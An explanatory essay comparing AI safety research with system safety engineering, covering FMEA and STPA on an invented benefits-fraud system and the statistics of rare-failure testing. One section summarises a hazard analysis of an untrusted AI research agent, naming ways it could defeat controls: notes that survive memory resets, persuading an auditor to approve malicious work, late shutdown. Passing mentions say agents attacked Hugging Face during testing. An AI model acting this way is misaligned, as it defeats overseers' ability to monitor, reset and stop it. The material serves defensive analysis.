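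| Venues | Using machine learning to build safety-critical systems | Safety of systems that contain machine learning | Using machine learning to analyse safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning | 23 | 19 | 11 |

To their surprise, the first two columns were about equal. The expected gap appeared only when they added two transport conferences. At one of these, the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, they found no papers in six years on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. They concluded that their suspicion would have been right before 2020, when such papers became more common.

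The top row shows that the safety community had noticed machine learning by then, but mostly as a tool. At the safety venues, papers that used machine learning to analyse safety outnumbered papers about the safety of systems containing it by more than three to one.

These numbers are small and rough. The middle column adds up to 41, but Askarpour and colleagues give a total of 36 elsewhere in the paper. They searched by words in titles, and the 140 papers include two on "safe screening rules" for regression, which discard variables without changing the answer and have nothing to do with accidents. They also left out ethics venues and did not look at who worked with whom.

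### Dobbe's case against technical AI safety

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has argued at length that concentrating on the model is a mistake, which counting papers can't establish. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies to AI the lessons that Leveson drew from software accidents. He criticizes "AI safety" research for dealing mostly with the mathematical description of the model, such as its objective, inputs and data, and neglecting how people use it.

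One of Dobbe's examples is predictive policing, where a model forecasts where crime is likely. Even if the developers adjust the model until its outputs pass a fairness test, the police will still make more arrests in some neighbourhoods if they already patrol them more heavily and use their discretion there. The next model is trained on those arrests, so it forecasts more crime in the same neighbourhoods. Testing the first model's outputs cannot prevent this, because the feedback depends on what the police do. Dobbe would define the system to include where the data came from and what officers do with the forecasts.

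Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a risk classification system. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. In system safety, anything that controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of how the process responds. In his analysis, the Dutch system acted on illegitimate inputs, took no account of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguard against false accusations. The diagnosis is convincing, but he made it in hindsight, so it doesn't show that an analyst would have thought of the families beforehand.

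Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of nearly 300 pages by 96 experts, published shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The report's glossary describes a system as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters, which excludes the user. It defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". In Dobbe's view, this repeats the confusion of safety with reliability that Leveson warned against.

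Face recognition can work perfectly and still be used to persecute a minority. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because airlines update the forecasts with fresh measurements and train pilots for sudden changes.

Dobbe acknowledges that the international report calls for system safety approaches but complains that its summary omits this recommendation, so part of the dispute is about emphasis.

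Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron because of what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do or should never do. Large generative models are an extreme case, since even their developers cannot explain their inner workings. Dobbe suggests that simpler models may often be better for safety-critical uses.

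The word "oxymoron" is too strong. A steel bolt is also general-purpose, and nobody can certify one as safe without knowing what it will hold together, but engineers can still build bridges with bolts because they know how much load a bolt will bear. Language models have no equivalent rating, and Dobbe's argument about inscrutable software explains why one will be hard to produce. That is a good reason for caution in a hospital, but it doesn't show that safe use is impossible.

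### Khlaaf on borrowed methods

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes a related case from inside the assurance profession. The security company Trail of Bits published her paper in March 2023. (A preprint server has carried it only since 2026, so it can look newer than it is.)

Khlaaf mainly criticises the habit of treating alignment as safety. In her example, an automated car must move into the correct lane before a turn. This is an ordinary requirement, which describes what the car is for and serves the passenger. The corresponding safety requirement protects other road users, who gain nothing from the turn. It forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if one of them, travelling at a legal speed, would then have to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². Khlaaf argues that alignment is an ordinary requirement because it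 is about meeting someone's intentions. A developer who equates alignment with safety can skip asking whom those intentions might hurt.

An alignment researcher could reply that human values include not endangering others, so a fully aligned car would satisfy both requirements. Khlaaf answers that even well-intentioned specifications have unexplored consequences, and someone must do a risk assessment to find them.

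She is equally critical of AI researchers who do borrow from engineering. In computer security, "red teaming" is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect an intruder and respond. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, which she thinks is closer to stress testing. Some have also adopted FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), a technique for hardware parts that fail at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software does not wear out; a bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, and only a design change will remove it.

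Khlaaf proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving, which describes the conditions under which a system is supposed to work properly. A car may be fit for a motorway in clear weather but not for a city in snow. Similarly, aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, and no procedure exists for certifying vehicles in general. General-purpose models have no such description, so she considers their overall risk intractable to assess and wants each intended use assessed separately. A hospital that buys one model for one task could manage this, but it would be much harder for the developer of a chatbot that people use for purposes as different as filing tax returns and coping with bereavement.

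### Why AI researchers stay with the model

Dobbe and Khlaaf offer several explanations for the gap, and others are plausible. We can check most of these explanations against the counts, at least roughly.

The simplest explanation for the gap is that models are more convenient to study than the systems that use them. Anyone can download a model or a dataset and publish a score, whereas a bank's lending process is private. If access is the obstacle, researchers should look beyond the model where access is easy, and they do so when they measure trust. In the review by Rismani and colleagues, 81 of the 84 measures of trust examine how users respond to a system, which a researcher can study with little more than volunteers and a questionnaire.

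Comparing fairness with energy use suggests that access isn't the only obstacle. Researchers can measure a full system's energy use by adding up what each stage consumes, but they cannot work out the fairness of a bank's decision by adding the fairness of a dataset to the fairness of a model. Even with complete access to the bank, they would have to work out how the parts affect one another.

Ethical principles may also contribute to the gap, because they name properties without specifying a context of use. This helps explain why so few measures have a threshold, since an error rate that is tolerable for film recommendations would be unacceptable for parole decisions. It explains the focus on models less well. Most measures with an explicit criterion are about fairness, yet nearly nine in ten fairness measures apply to the model or its output, so a clear criterion doesn't seem to lead researchers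 to assess the whole system.

General-purpose models make the problem harder, for the reasons Khlaaf gives, but they arrived too late to have caused the gap. Rismani and colleagues mostly reviewed measures for systems with a specific application, from papers that largely predate the spread of chatbots, and these measures already focused on components. Uber's car and the health-care algorithm each had a single, well-defined job. Giving every chatbot a precise specification would therefore not end the habit of focusing on components.

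Differences in training and venues are probably more important. Dobbe points out that software engineers and computer scientists dominate the field and naturally turn to the tools they know. The post *Talk: Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research* reports that AI safety researchers tend to know the related work in computer science but not the larger and older community of safety engineers. Roytburg and Miller likewise blame separate conferences, funding and university departments for the divide they measured. Their data can't confirm this, though, because people with different interests would also go to different conferences. The barrier is not very high, either, since Dobbe presented his work on system safety at FAccT in 2022.

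Developers also have a commercial reason to neglect the wider system. Redesigning a whole product takes longer than adding another filter to the model, and Dobbe says that competition tends to favour the quicker fix. This explains companies' choices well, but it doesn't easily explain those of academics, who have no product to launch. Aircraft makers also want to sell sooner, but they need a certificate first, so commercial pressure explains the most where no authority requires evidence about the whole system.

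### What keeps the engineers away

One reason for the gap on the dependability side is the field's traditional concern with physical harm. In *AI Safety Navigating the Expanding Landscape of Potential Harms*, published in the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the safety engineers Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether their profession could realistically extend its scope to the less tangible moral, social and economic harms of AI. That they still needed to ask suggests that most of their colleagues had not yet done so. The ethics review made the opposite omission by excluding cars and robots.

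Engineers may also lack knowledge of AI. In a post titled *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a contributor to an engineers' mailing list writes that perhaps one or two of the people he knows in a standards project had any experience with AI before the project began. He thinks functional safety specialists, who make sure protective functions work when needed, have a duty to learn about AI if others are pushing to use it. This is one person's impression of his acquaintances, but it fits the survey by Askarpour and colleagues, which found that safety venues published little about systems that contain machine learning.

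Paywalls are a less convincing explanation. Many safety standards cost money, which must put off students and small companies, but Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and the handbook for STPA, the hazard analysis method that grew out of her work, are free to read online. Anyone who wanted to apply system safety to a credit model could have started with those.

The slowness of engineering methods could matter more, because a thorough analysis may be out of date a few months later, when the developer replaces the model. There seems to be little published evidence on how often this deters developers from using these methods.

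Some engineers also reportedly doubt that AI raises new problems. If they believe existing methods already cover it, they have no reason to read the AI literature. Published work offers only weak evidence of this doubt, since the engineers who write about AI are mostly those who take it seriously. Khlaaf, for example, argues that some established methods do not carry over to AI.

### The case against a simple divide

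Dobbe wrote in 2022 that AI researchers and policymakers had not yet learned the lessons of system safety. This was a little unfair to the dependability researchers who had been working on the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby, who want engineers to build safe systems around untrusted AI, first wrote about AI assurance more than 35 years ago. They wrote their 2025 paper in response to a conference's call for submissions on how AI developers' safety frameworks could adopt the best practices of other industries, so some people in AI were asking for help.

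The two literatures have also moved closer since Askarpour and colleagues did their count. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies and finds that their number rose sharply from 2024 onwards. Part of the increase may reflect the growth of AI research in general, and 35 of the 112 were preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) covers research on reusable templates for assurance cases. It finds that SAFECOMP published the most papers, but the top nine venues also include a workshop on AI safety at AAAI, a leading AI conference.

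Some AI safety researchers now present their field as engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering "increasingly popular". A 2026 talk at the Technical AI Safety Conference, published as *Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control*, borrows the title of Leveson's book and applies her ideas to the danger that people lose control of AI. Critics can therefore no longer assume that AI researchers have never heard of system safety, although neither publication proves that engineers and AI researchers work together.

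A more serious objection is that the inherited methods may not fit, and Khlaaf herself describes two obstacles. Engineers normally begin by deciding how much risk is tolerable for each hazard, but nobody can yet quantify the new kinds of failure in machine learning as engineers have for industrial control systems. Engineers also gain confidence in conventional software by analysing its code, proving properties and testing thoroughly. Those techniques rely on the design determining the behaviour, whereas the design of a machine-learning model determines only how it learns, and what it learns depends on the data. Engineers who follow Khlaaf's advice will therefore still need, at some point, a number or a proof that nobody can supply.

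Other risks don't have the clear context of use that both critics ask for. If a model gives workable instructions for a biological weapon, it hardly matters whether the user reached it through a homework assistant or a search engine. The surrounding system then includes everyone with an internet connection, and the developer controls little of it beyond the model and access to it. Testing the model's outputs is a sensible precaution, even if it isn't enough to support a safety claim. An assessment that starts from customers' intended use can also come too late, as it would have in July 2026, when agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. An engineer could fairly respond that a test laboratory is also a system and needs its own hazard analysis.

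Finally, there are harms that neither tradition handles well. The *International AI Safety Report* lists labour market disruption and the concentration of market power among the risks of general-purpose AI. Engineers have little experience with hazards that emerge from thousands of separate, lawful decisions to buy a product. Ethics researchers discuss such harms more readily, but none of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected dealt with socio-economic harm to society at large.

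## Hazard analysis applied to social and ethical harms

Rismani and colleagues' review of ethics measures found nobody who had traced a component's score to a harm that users later suffered. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to make that connection, preferably before the harm occurs. They developed it for military equipment, aircraft and power stations, where the harm is usually death or injury, so it isn't obvious that it also works for harms such as a false accusation or a lost income.

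An invented case makes the methods easier to compare. A city pays housing benefit to several thousand families. Each month a machine learning model gives every family a fraud score from 0 to 100, and a caseworker investigates any family that scores 80 or more. The caseworker can request documents, suspend the payments or close the case. The family can appeal to an office that can order the city to resume payments.

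### FMEA and its disputed arithmetic

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe it in six steps:

1. List the steps of a process or the functions of a device.
2. For each one, write down the ways it could go wrong, which are the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
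4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that would reveal the failure and score detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means that people are least likely to notice.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number", and deal with the highest numbers first.

In the city, one step is sending a letter that asks a family for documents. The letter might go to an old address, so the family never replies and loses its benefit (severity 8). The cause would be an out-of-date address register (occurrence 4). The only control is that the post office returns some letters, but nobody counts them (detection 6). The risk priority number is 8 × 4 × 6 = 192.

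That number looks more precise than it is. The three scores are ordinal, so they rank things without specifying how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, which is how the multiplication treats it.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eligible family loses its home | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
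| A confusing letter leads to a needless phone call | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

Based on the product, the city should fix the confusing letter first. If the team decides that 9 is too low for the loss of a home and changes it to 90, the first product rises to 360 and the ranking reverses, even though the severities are in the same order and nothing in the city has changed. The original ranking therefore depended on the gaps between the scores, which nobody had justified.

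Multiplying the scores can also give very different failures the same result. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different products. A product of 60 can represent a rare catastrophe that is hard to notice (10 × 1 × 6) or a constant nuisance that is easy to notice (2 × 10 × 3).

The number is a reasonable way to roughly sort a long list, provided that the team looks at every severe failure whatever its product. It is much harder to defend as a threshold below which failures are acceptable. Khlaaf's point about measurable failure rates also applies here. The city could count returned letters for a year to get a reasonable occurrence score, but it can only guess how often the model will flag the wrong families after the benefit rules next change.

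### STPA, from losses to requirements

Leveson and John Thomas set out the steps of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in a 2018 handbook. Analysts using STPA begin with the harm and work back, whereas in an FMEA they begin with the parts and work forwards to the harm.

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a harm is called a loss, and it can involve anything that stakeholders value and are unwilling to give up, whether or not it is physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes fairness and reputation among the things that stakeholders can lose.

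The analysts then draw a boundary around the parts that somebody in the system can control, and look inside that boundary for hazards, which are states that can lead to a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of builders repairing a roof, who can fence the edge of that roof but not the neighbour's.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. Each controller needs a way to act (its control actions), a way to observe the result (feedback) and a model of the process, as in Dobbe's analysis of the Dutch benefits scandal. For a human controller, the model is what the person believes is happening, and a wrong belief can lead to a harmful action even if nothing has broken.

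The analysts then go through the control actions one at a time. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller doesn't take it when it is necessary.
2. The controller takes it when it causes a hazard.
3. The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up for too long.

Finally, they look for loss scenarios, which are the reasons a controller might act in one of these ways, such as a wrong belief, missing feedback or a bad decision rule. They derive the design requirements from these scenarios.

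STPA doesn't use scores, so it avoids the problem of multiplying them. However, a team that finds 40 unsafe control actions has to decide for itself which to fix first. The team can start with those that lead to the worst losses, but STPA doesn't help it judge which are most likely.

### A family without its benefit

In the invented city, the loss is that a family entitled to benefits falls into debt or loses its home because the city stopped paying. The hazard is that the city is withholding payments from an eligible family. This doesn't always lead to the loss, since a family with savings can get through a month or two without the money. The hazard lies inside the system boundary because the city controls whether it pays residents, though not how much they have saved.

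| Controller | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare department | Sets the score threshold and the caseworkers' targets | Monthly total of money recovered |
| Caseworker | Suspends or continues payments | Fraud score, documents from the family |
| Appeals office | Orders the city to resume payments | The family's appeal, the caseworker's file |

The table shows that neither the caseworker nor the department hears when the appeals office reverses a decision, so both can go on believing that the scores are nearly always right. The model isn't listed as a controller because it only gives the caseworker a score. If the department ordered caseworkers to suspend every family with a score above 95, the model would in effect decide which families to suspend.

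Going through the four ways for each control action produces a long list. Some of the items concern a different loss, as when a caseworker fails to suspend a fraudulent claim and the city loses money. Two of those that endanger eligible families are:

- The caseworker suspends an eligible family's payments because of a high score (the second way).
- The appeals office orders the city to resume payments only after the family has missed its rent (the third way).

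| Unsafe control action | Why it might happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker suspends payments | The caseworker reads a score of 85 as an 85 percent chance of fraud, and never hears of reversals | The screen must show how many past families with similar scores were eligible, counting reversals on appeal |
| Caseworker suspends payments | The family couldn't read the letter, and the caseworker takes its silence as a sign of guilt | The payment software must reject a suspension until the caseworker has reached the family in a language it understands and recorded evidence beyond the score |
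| Appeals office acts too late | The office takes appeals in order of arrival and can't see which families are without money | Appeals from unpaid families must go first, and payments must resume after ten days if the office hasn't decided |

None of these requirements changes the model. The last one costs money, because some of the families the city pays while they wait will turn out to have committed fraud. The analysis reveals this conflict between two losses but doesn't resolve it.

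Suppose the city had only tested the model for fairness. A common test compares false positive rates, here the share of eligible families that the model wrongly flags. Take 1,000 eligible families who speak the official language and 1,000 who don't.

| Eligible families | Speak the official language | Speak another language |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged by the model | 50 | 50 |
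| Don't answer the letter in time and lose their payments | 5 | 25 |
| Still unpaid when the rent is due | 1 | 15 |

The false positive rate is 5 percent in both groups, so the model passes a fairness check based on that rate. But families who speak another language are 15 times as likely to have no money on the day the rent is due. The cause is outside the model, in a letter sent in the wrong language. An FMEA of the letters could miss it too, because an accurate letter that arrives on time hasn't failed in any obvious sense.

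The fairness metric was sound, but the city applied it to the second row. It would have found the problem at once by applying the metric to the last row, and the main contribution of the STPA is to show that this is the row to measure. The city would still have to test the model, because no diagram of the control structure would have revealed that a model flagged one group twice as often as the other.

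### First reactions in the industry

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 AI industry practitioners at six companies about FMEA and STPA between June and August 2022. All worked on social and ethical risks, 11 as researchers, nine as analysts or advisers, eight as managers and two as engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each method, giving their impressions and talking through how they would apply it to an AI system they had assessed before.

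The practitioners had improvised their existing practices and had no common definition of a social or ethical risk. One product manager remarked that sociologists think in terms of harm while engineers think in terms of failure. The practitioners welcomed the structure that STPA and FMEA offered. Many liked that STPA starts from people and what they could lose, but thought FMEA left out the social context unless the analyst already knew it. They also wondered whether "effect" in an FMEA should record harm to the company or to the public.

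Some of their doubts were about the methods themselves. One research scientist, speaking of risk assessment in general, said that you can't know whether a future harm is 10 or 90 percent likely, which suggests that an occurrence score would be hard to assign. An ethicist warned that an STPA diagram replaces social relationships with simplified stand-ins. Others asked how either method would work for a model that has no defined application.

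The more practical doubts were about the companies. Product teams earn recognition for launching things, and a product manager thought both methods were so far from the engineering culture that companies would have to hire a new kind of employee.

Ten minutes is too short to find out whether people can use an idea, though it is enough to find out whether they like it. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, and only two were engineers, even though engineers would have to make many of the resulting changes.

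Rismani and colleagues also identify a limit that more practice wouldn't remove. Applying FMEA or STPA to software that classifies people by gender could make it marginally safer, but wouldn't settle whether anyone should automate that judgement. Similarly, the welfare system analysis above produced better letters and faster appeals, but didn't require the city to consider doing without fraud scores.

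### What the analyses found

For *Beyond the ML Model*, the researchers themselves analysed professional artists' use of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. The lead author then applied both methods to three stages of a product's life, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

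| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker using the product | 11 | 9 |

Both totals are 47, and the lists partly overlap. Both methods found that the filter that removes non-English text from the training data may also remove English words that are new or that only certain social groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the product could fail to recognise words that artists from those groups use. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this failure.

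Only the STPA revealed problems between teams. In one of its unsafe control actions, the team responsible for ethics sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build them in. This could lead to all three hazards the researchers had listed for the training data: poor quality, harmful content and a lack of diversity. Nobody could find this problem by inspecting the model or the filters.

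The researchers found an impressive amount given that they had no detailed knowledge of any particular model. But a long list of findings isn't necessarily good, and they had no comparison group that brainstormed for the same number of hours without a method. They admit that predictions of failures that haven't happened are hard to validate, and they could only check their findings against the existing literature.

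*From Silos to Systems* extends STPA to three systems that use different kinds of machine learning. The first is a Dutch model that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. The second is a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses automatically for people with diabetes. The third is the use of text-to-image models for storyboards, a case that again draws on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. From these cases, Rismani and colleagues developed a guideline called PHASE (process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems).

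The clearest examples came from the sepsis case, where one hazard is that the training data might contain signs that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model could then learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion instead of the infection. It might score very well for accuracy on similar records and still be useless as an early warning.

The researchers also drew two versions of the control structure for the ward. The alarm is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, and a control on them if the hospital requires them to act on it. They point out that a baby could die because a doctor misread an imperfect alarm or trusted it too much, even if an audit of the model's accuracy or fairness found nothing wrong.

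PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but adapts them to AI. Analysts consider social harms, such as a loss of privacy or autonomy, alongside injuries and poor performance. They also look for loss scenarios in which a model changes after an update or retraining but its safeguards aren't adjusted to match. Operators change conventional systems too, but probably less often and more predictably.

### Losses that nobody lists

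Every later step in an STPA builds on the list of losses, so a loss omitted there is missing from the rest of the analysis. The text-to-image study lists six possible losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. It omits artists' livelihoods and their control over their own work, although the paper mentions elsewhere that artists worry about both.

The worked example that comes with PHASE has a similar problem. It analyses COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and the four losses it lists are the developer's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility and privacy. Defendants drawing up the list would probably have put their liberty first, but it has no entry of its own, so an extra year in prison caused by a wrong prediction has to be counted under "justice".

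Rismani and colleagues argue that writing down the losses first at least makes omissions visible and open to challenge. Anyone who reads these two lists can indeed spot the gaps, but companies rarely publish such documents. The 15 artists in the earlier study described what they valued but didn't take part in the analysis. In the invented city, analysts could easily have asked a few families what happened after their payments stopped, and the families would probably have mentioned the letter before any analyst thought of it.

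Analysts also influence the results less obviously, by deciding where the system boundary lies, who counts as a controller and what makes an action unsafe. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists. In their own studies, however, the lead author carried out each analysis and the co-authors commented on it. We therefore don't know how much two competent analysts would disagree about the same system, though finding out would take fairly little work.

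Diffuse harms are harder to deal with. Several interviewed practitioners found it difficult to set meaningful boundaries, and some asked how anyone could draw a control structure for ecological harm. For the storyboards, Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary and narrowed it to making and sharing one particular output. Someone can then prevent a harmful image by changing the prompt, adjusting a filter or deciding not to publish. But if the model makes a million storyboards look slightly more alike, each one could be harmless, and no filmmaker or client controls the combined effect.

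The welfare system has diffuse effects too. Eligible families might hear about the investigations and stop applying. The city could bring this effect inside the system boundary by tracking applications, because it alone pays the benefit. No organization is in a similar position to track effects on visual culture.

### An AI agent inside the company

The practitioners' doubts about models without a defined application are most pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) avoids this problem by analysing one deployment, in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent can be trusted. The company wants to stop the agent from sending confidential code outside the company. Its safeguards include other models that monitor the agent, people who audit suspicious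 work, regular resets of the agent's memory, and a team that can shut the agent down.

Mylius took this scenario from an existing sketch of a safety case. His analysis has six losses and 18 hazards, of which he follows one loss and one hazard through to the end. He examines four unsafe control actions in detail:

- The team shuts the agent down too late.
- A memory reset doesn't fully work.
- A human auditor approves malicious work.
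- The agent saves notes in the company's files, where they survive the resets.

His explanations combine technical and human causes. The late shutdown can result from pressure to finish research, which the people who wrote the shutdown procedure had not foreseen. The auditor's mistake requires both a way for the agent to argue its case and an auditor who is open to persuasion, so testing the software and the auditor separately could miss the danger.

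AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but, according to Mylius, no systematic method for finding hazards. He concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods "may" miss. The "may" is appropriate, since participants in a good workshop could easily have thought of a gullible auditor. He recommends a pilot in which one or two people carry out an STPA and compare the results with those of the company's current techniques. Until someone does this, there is little basis for estimating how much an STPA adds.

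Mylius demonstrates traceability more convincingly. The analysis links each scenario to a control action, a hazard and a loss, so when the company changes a safeguard, it can see which parts of the analysis to redo, which workshop notes rarely allow. He also suggests that language models could do some of the work, because the method divides it into small, well-defined tasks, though he cites researchers who consider such uses experimental.

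His example has the same limits as the studies of social harm. All six losses fall on the AI company, although he acknowledges that a full analysis might include other losses, such as harm to national security. The boundary includes the agent at work but excludes earlier testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether fewer people come to harm

None of these studies measured whether hazard analysis reduces harm. Rismani and colleagues write that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. They also note that its adoption in medical devices and cars came with new regulation and organisational changes, so the reduction can't be attributed to the methods alone. The pilots of PHASE, in a graduate course and several workshops, helped to improve the guideline but didn't test its effect on people other than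 the participants.

The closest thing to a result is a Google pilot, cited by Mylius, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of a service's reliability. They found defects and judged that an analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for a modest effort, but the engineers made that judgement in hindsight, and it concerned reliability, not harm to people.

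A proper test would be feasible for the welfare system. The city could introduce the new requirements in half of its offices, chosen at random, and count the eligible families in each half who are without their benefit on the day the rent is due. Someone independent would have to check who was eligible, because the caseworkers would have recorded many of those families as frauds.

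## What test results can show about rare failures

Counting failures would work in the welfare offices because a city with thousands of claimants probably stops some payments wrongly every month. Many failures that worry engineers are far rarer, so a test can easily finish without one. The assessor then has to decide how much a test with no failures proves.

### From accuracy to failure on demand

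A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of cases that a model gets right. A dependability claim is about future performance, and for a system used case by case, it gives the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails the next time someone uses it. The benchmark error rate can be far from this probability even when the test is fair and the arithmetic is correct.

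Software can have a failure probability even though, as Khlaaf notes, its bugs don't cause failures at random. The randomness comes from which case the software meets next. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, explain that engineers can still estimate how often real use will activate these bugs.

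The failure probability therefore depends on the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of case comes up in actual use. Suppose the hospital's X-ray model fails on 0.1 percent of images from fixed machines and 5 percent of images from portable ones. On a test set with 2 percent portable images, it scores 99.8 percent. In an intensive care unit where 60 percent of the images are portable, it fails on about 3 percent of them, or 15 times as often as the score suggests. (A single rate can also hide a much higher one for a particular group of patients.)

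A correct failure probability can still mislead people who forget to multiply it by the number of uses. If a system is right 99.9 percent of the time and people use it a million times a day, it fails about 1,000 times a day. Someone who uses it 700 times has about an even chance of seeing at least one failure. Yet the same system would get a perfect score on a 500-case benchmark about six times in ten.

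### How long a clean run has to be

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent. It passes one case with probability 1 − p and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A system whose failure probability is p or worse therefore has at most that chance of a clean run. If the chance is small and the run is clean anyway, the system is probably better than p. The confidence that its failure probability is below p is

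1 − (1 − p)^n

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs to run 29,956 cases, or about 30,000, without a failure. This is the smallest n for which 0.9999^n is no more than 0.05. For a failure probability p, the number of cases needed at 95 percent confidence is approximately 3/p.

The "95 percent" means that a system that fails once in 10,000 cases or more often would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95 percent chance of failing less often than that, because that chance also depends on how plausible such a low failure rate was before the test.

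Thirty thousand cases is an ordinary number in machine learning, but the rule also depends on how the test is run. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the tester must draw the cases at random from an accurate operational profile, reproduce the real environment, and correctly judge whether each result was a success. For the X-ray model, judging the results could mean following patients for months to find out who was really ill. The cases must also be independent. If the 30,000 images consist of 3,000 sets of ten near-copies, and the model treats all the copies in a set alike, the confidence falls from 95 percent to 26 percent.

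For the most demanding targets, testing would take impractically long. Aviation authorities require that no catastrophic failure be expected during the whole life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes, and so derive the familiar limit of about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They calculate that a test to support this would take about 10⁹ hours, or around 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

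That figure is lenient. It comes from a rule of thumb that, in the absence of other information, a system that has run for n hours without failure has about a 50–50 chance of surviving another n. By the confidence formula, 10⁹ hours without failure give only 63 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. For 95 percent confidence, the test would have to last about 340,000 years.

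Cars are a less extreme case, but still a difficult one. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that its self-driving car has a rate below 10 per billion, and about 3 billion miles to show a rate below 1 per billion. When Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) wrote *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Waymo had driven a little more than 20 million autonomous miles on real roads. It had also driven 10 billion miles in simulation, but those count only to the extent that simulated traffic causes the same failures as real traffic.

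### Starting with confidence in the design

Airliners have a good safety record, so their certification must rest on something other than test hours. Engineers examine the design and its construction until they have good reasons to believe it contains no serious fault. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that belief with a feasible amount of testing.

In the simplest version, which Strigini and Povyakalo published in 2013, the assessor states only one belief, the probability θ that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question and so will never fail in that way. Otherwise, the system has such a fault and fails on each case with some unknown probability p.

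Let x be the chance that the faulty system passes n tests, so x = (1 − p)^n. The overall chance of a clean test is then θ + (1 − θ)x. To survive m further cases as well, a faulty system has to pass n + m in a row, which it does with probability x^((n+m)/n). Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a system that has passed n cases will survive the next m:

(θ + (1 − θ)x^((n+m)/n)) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

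Because x is unknown, the assessor conservatively uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest result. Suppose the assessor is 95 percent sure that there is no relevant fault (θ = 0.95) and wants a result for ten times as many cases as the system has already passed (m = 10n). The lowest result is then about 0.96, at x ≈ 0.78.

That worst case, after 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, is a system that fails about once in 41,000 hours. Such a system has a 78 percent chance of passing the test and a 91 percent chance of failing during the next 100,000 hours. It is the worst case because a much less reliable system would probably have failed the test, while a much more reliable one would probably get through the next 100,000 hours without failing.

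The table gives the minimum chance of survival for different priors and different numbers of future cases.

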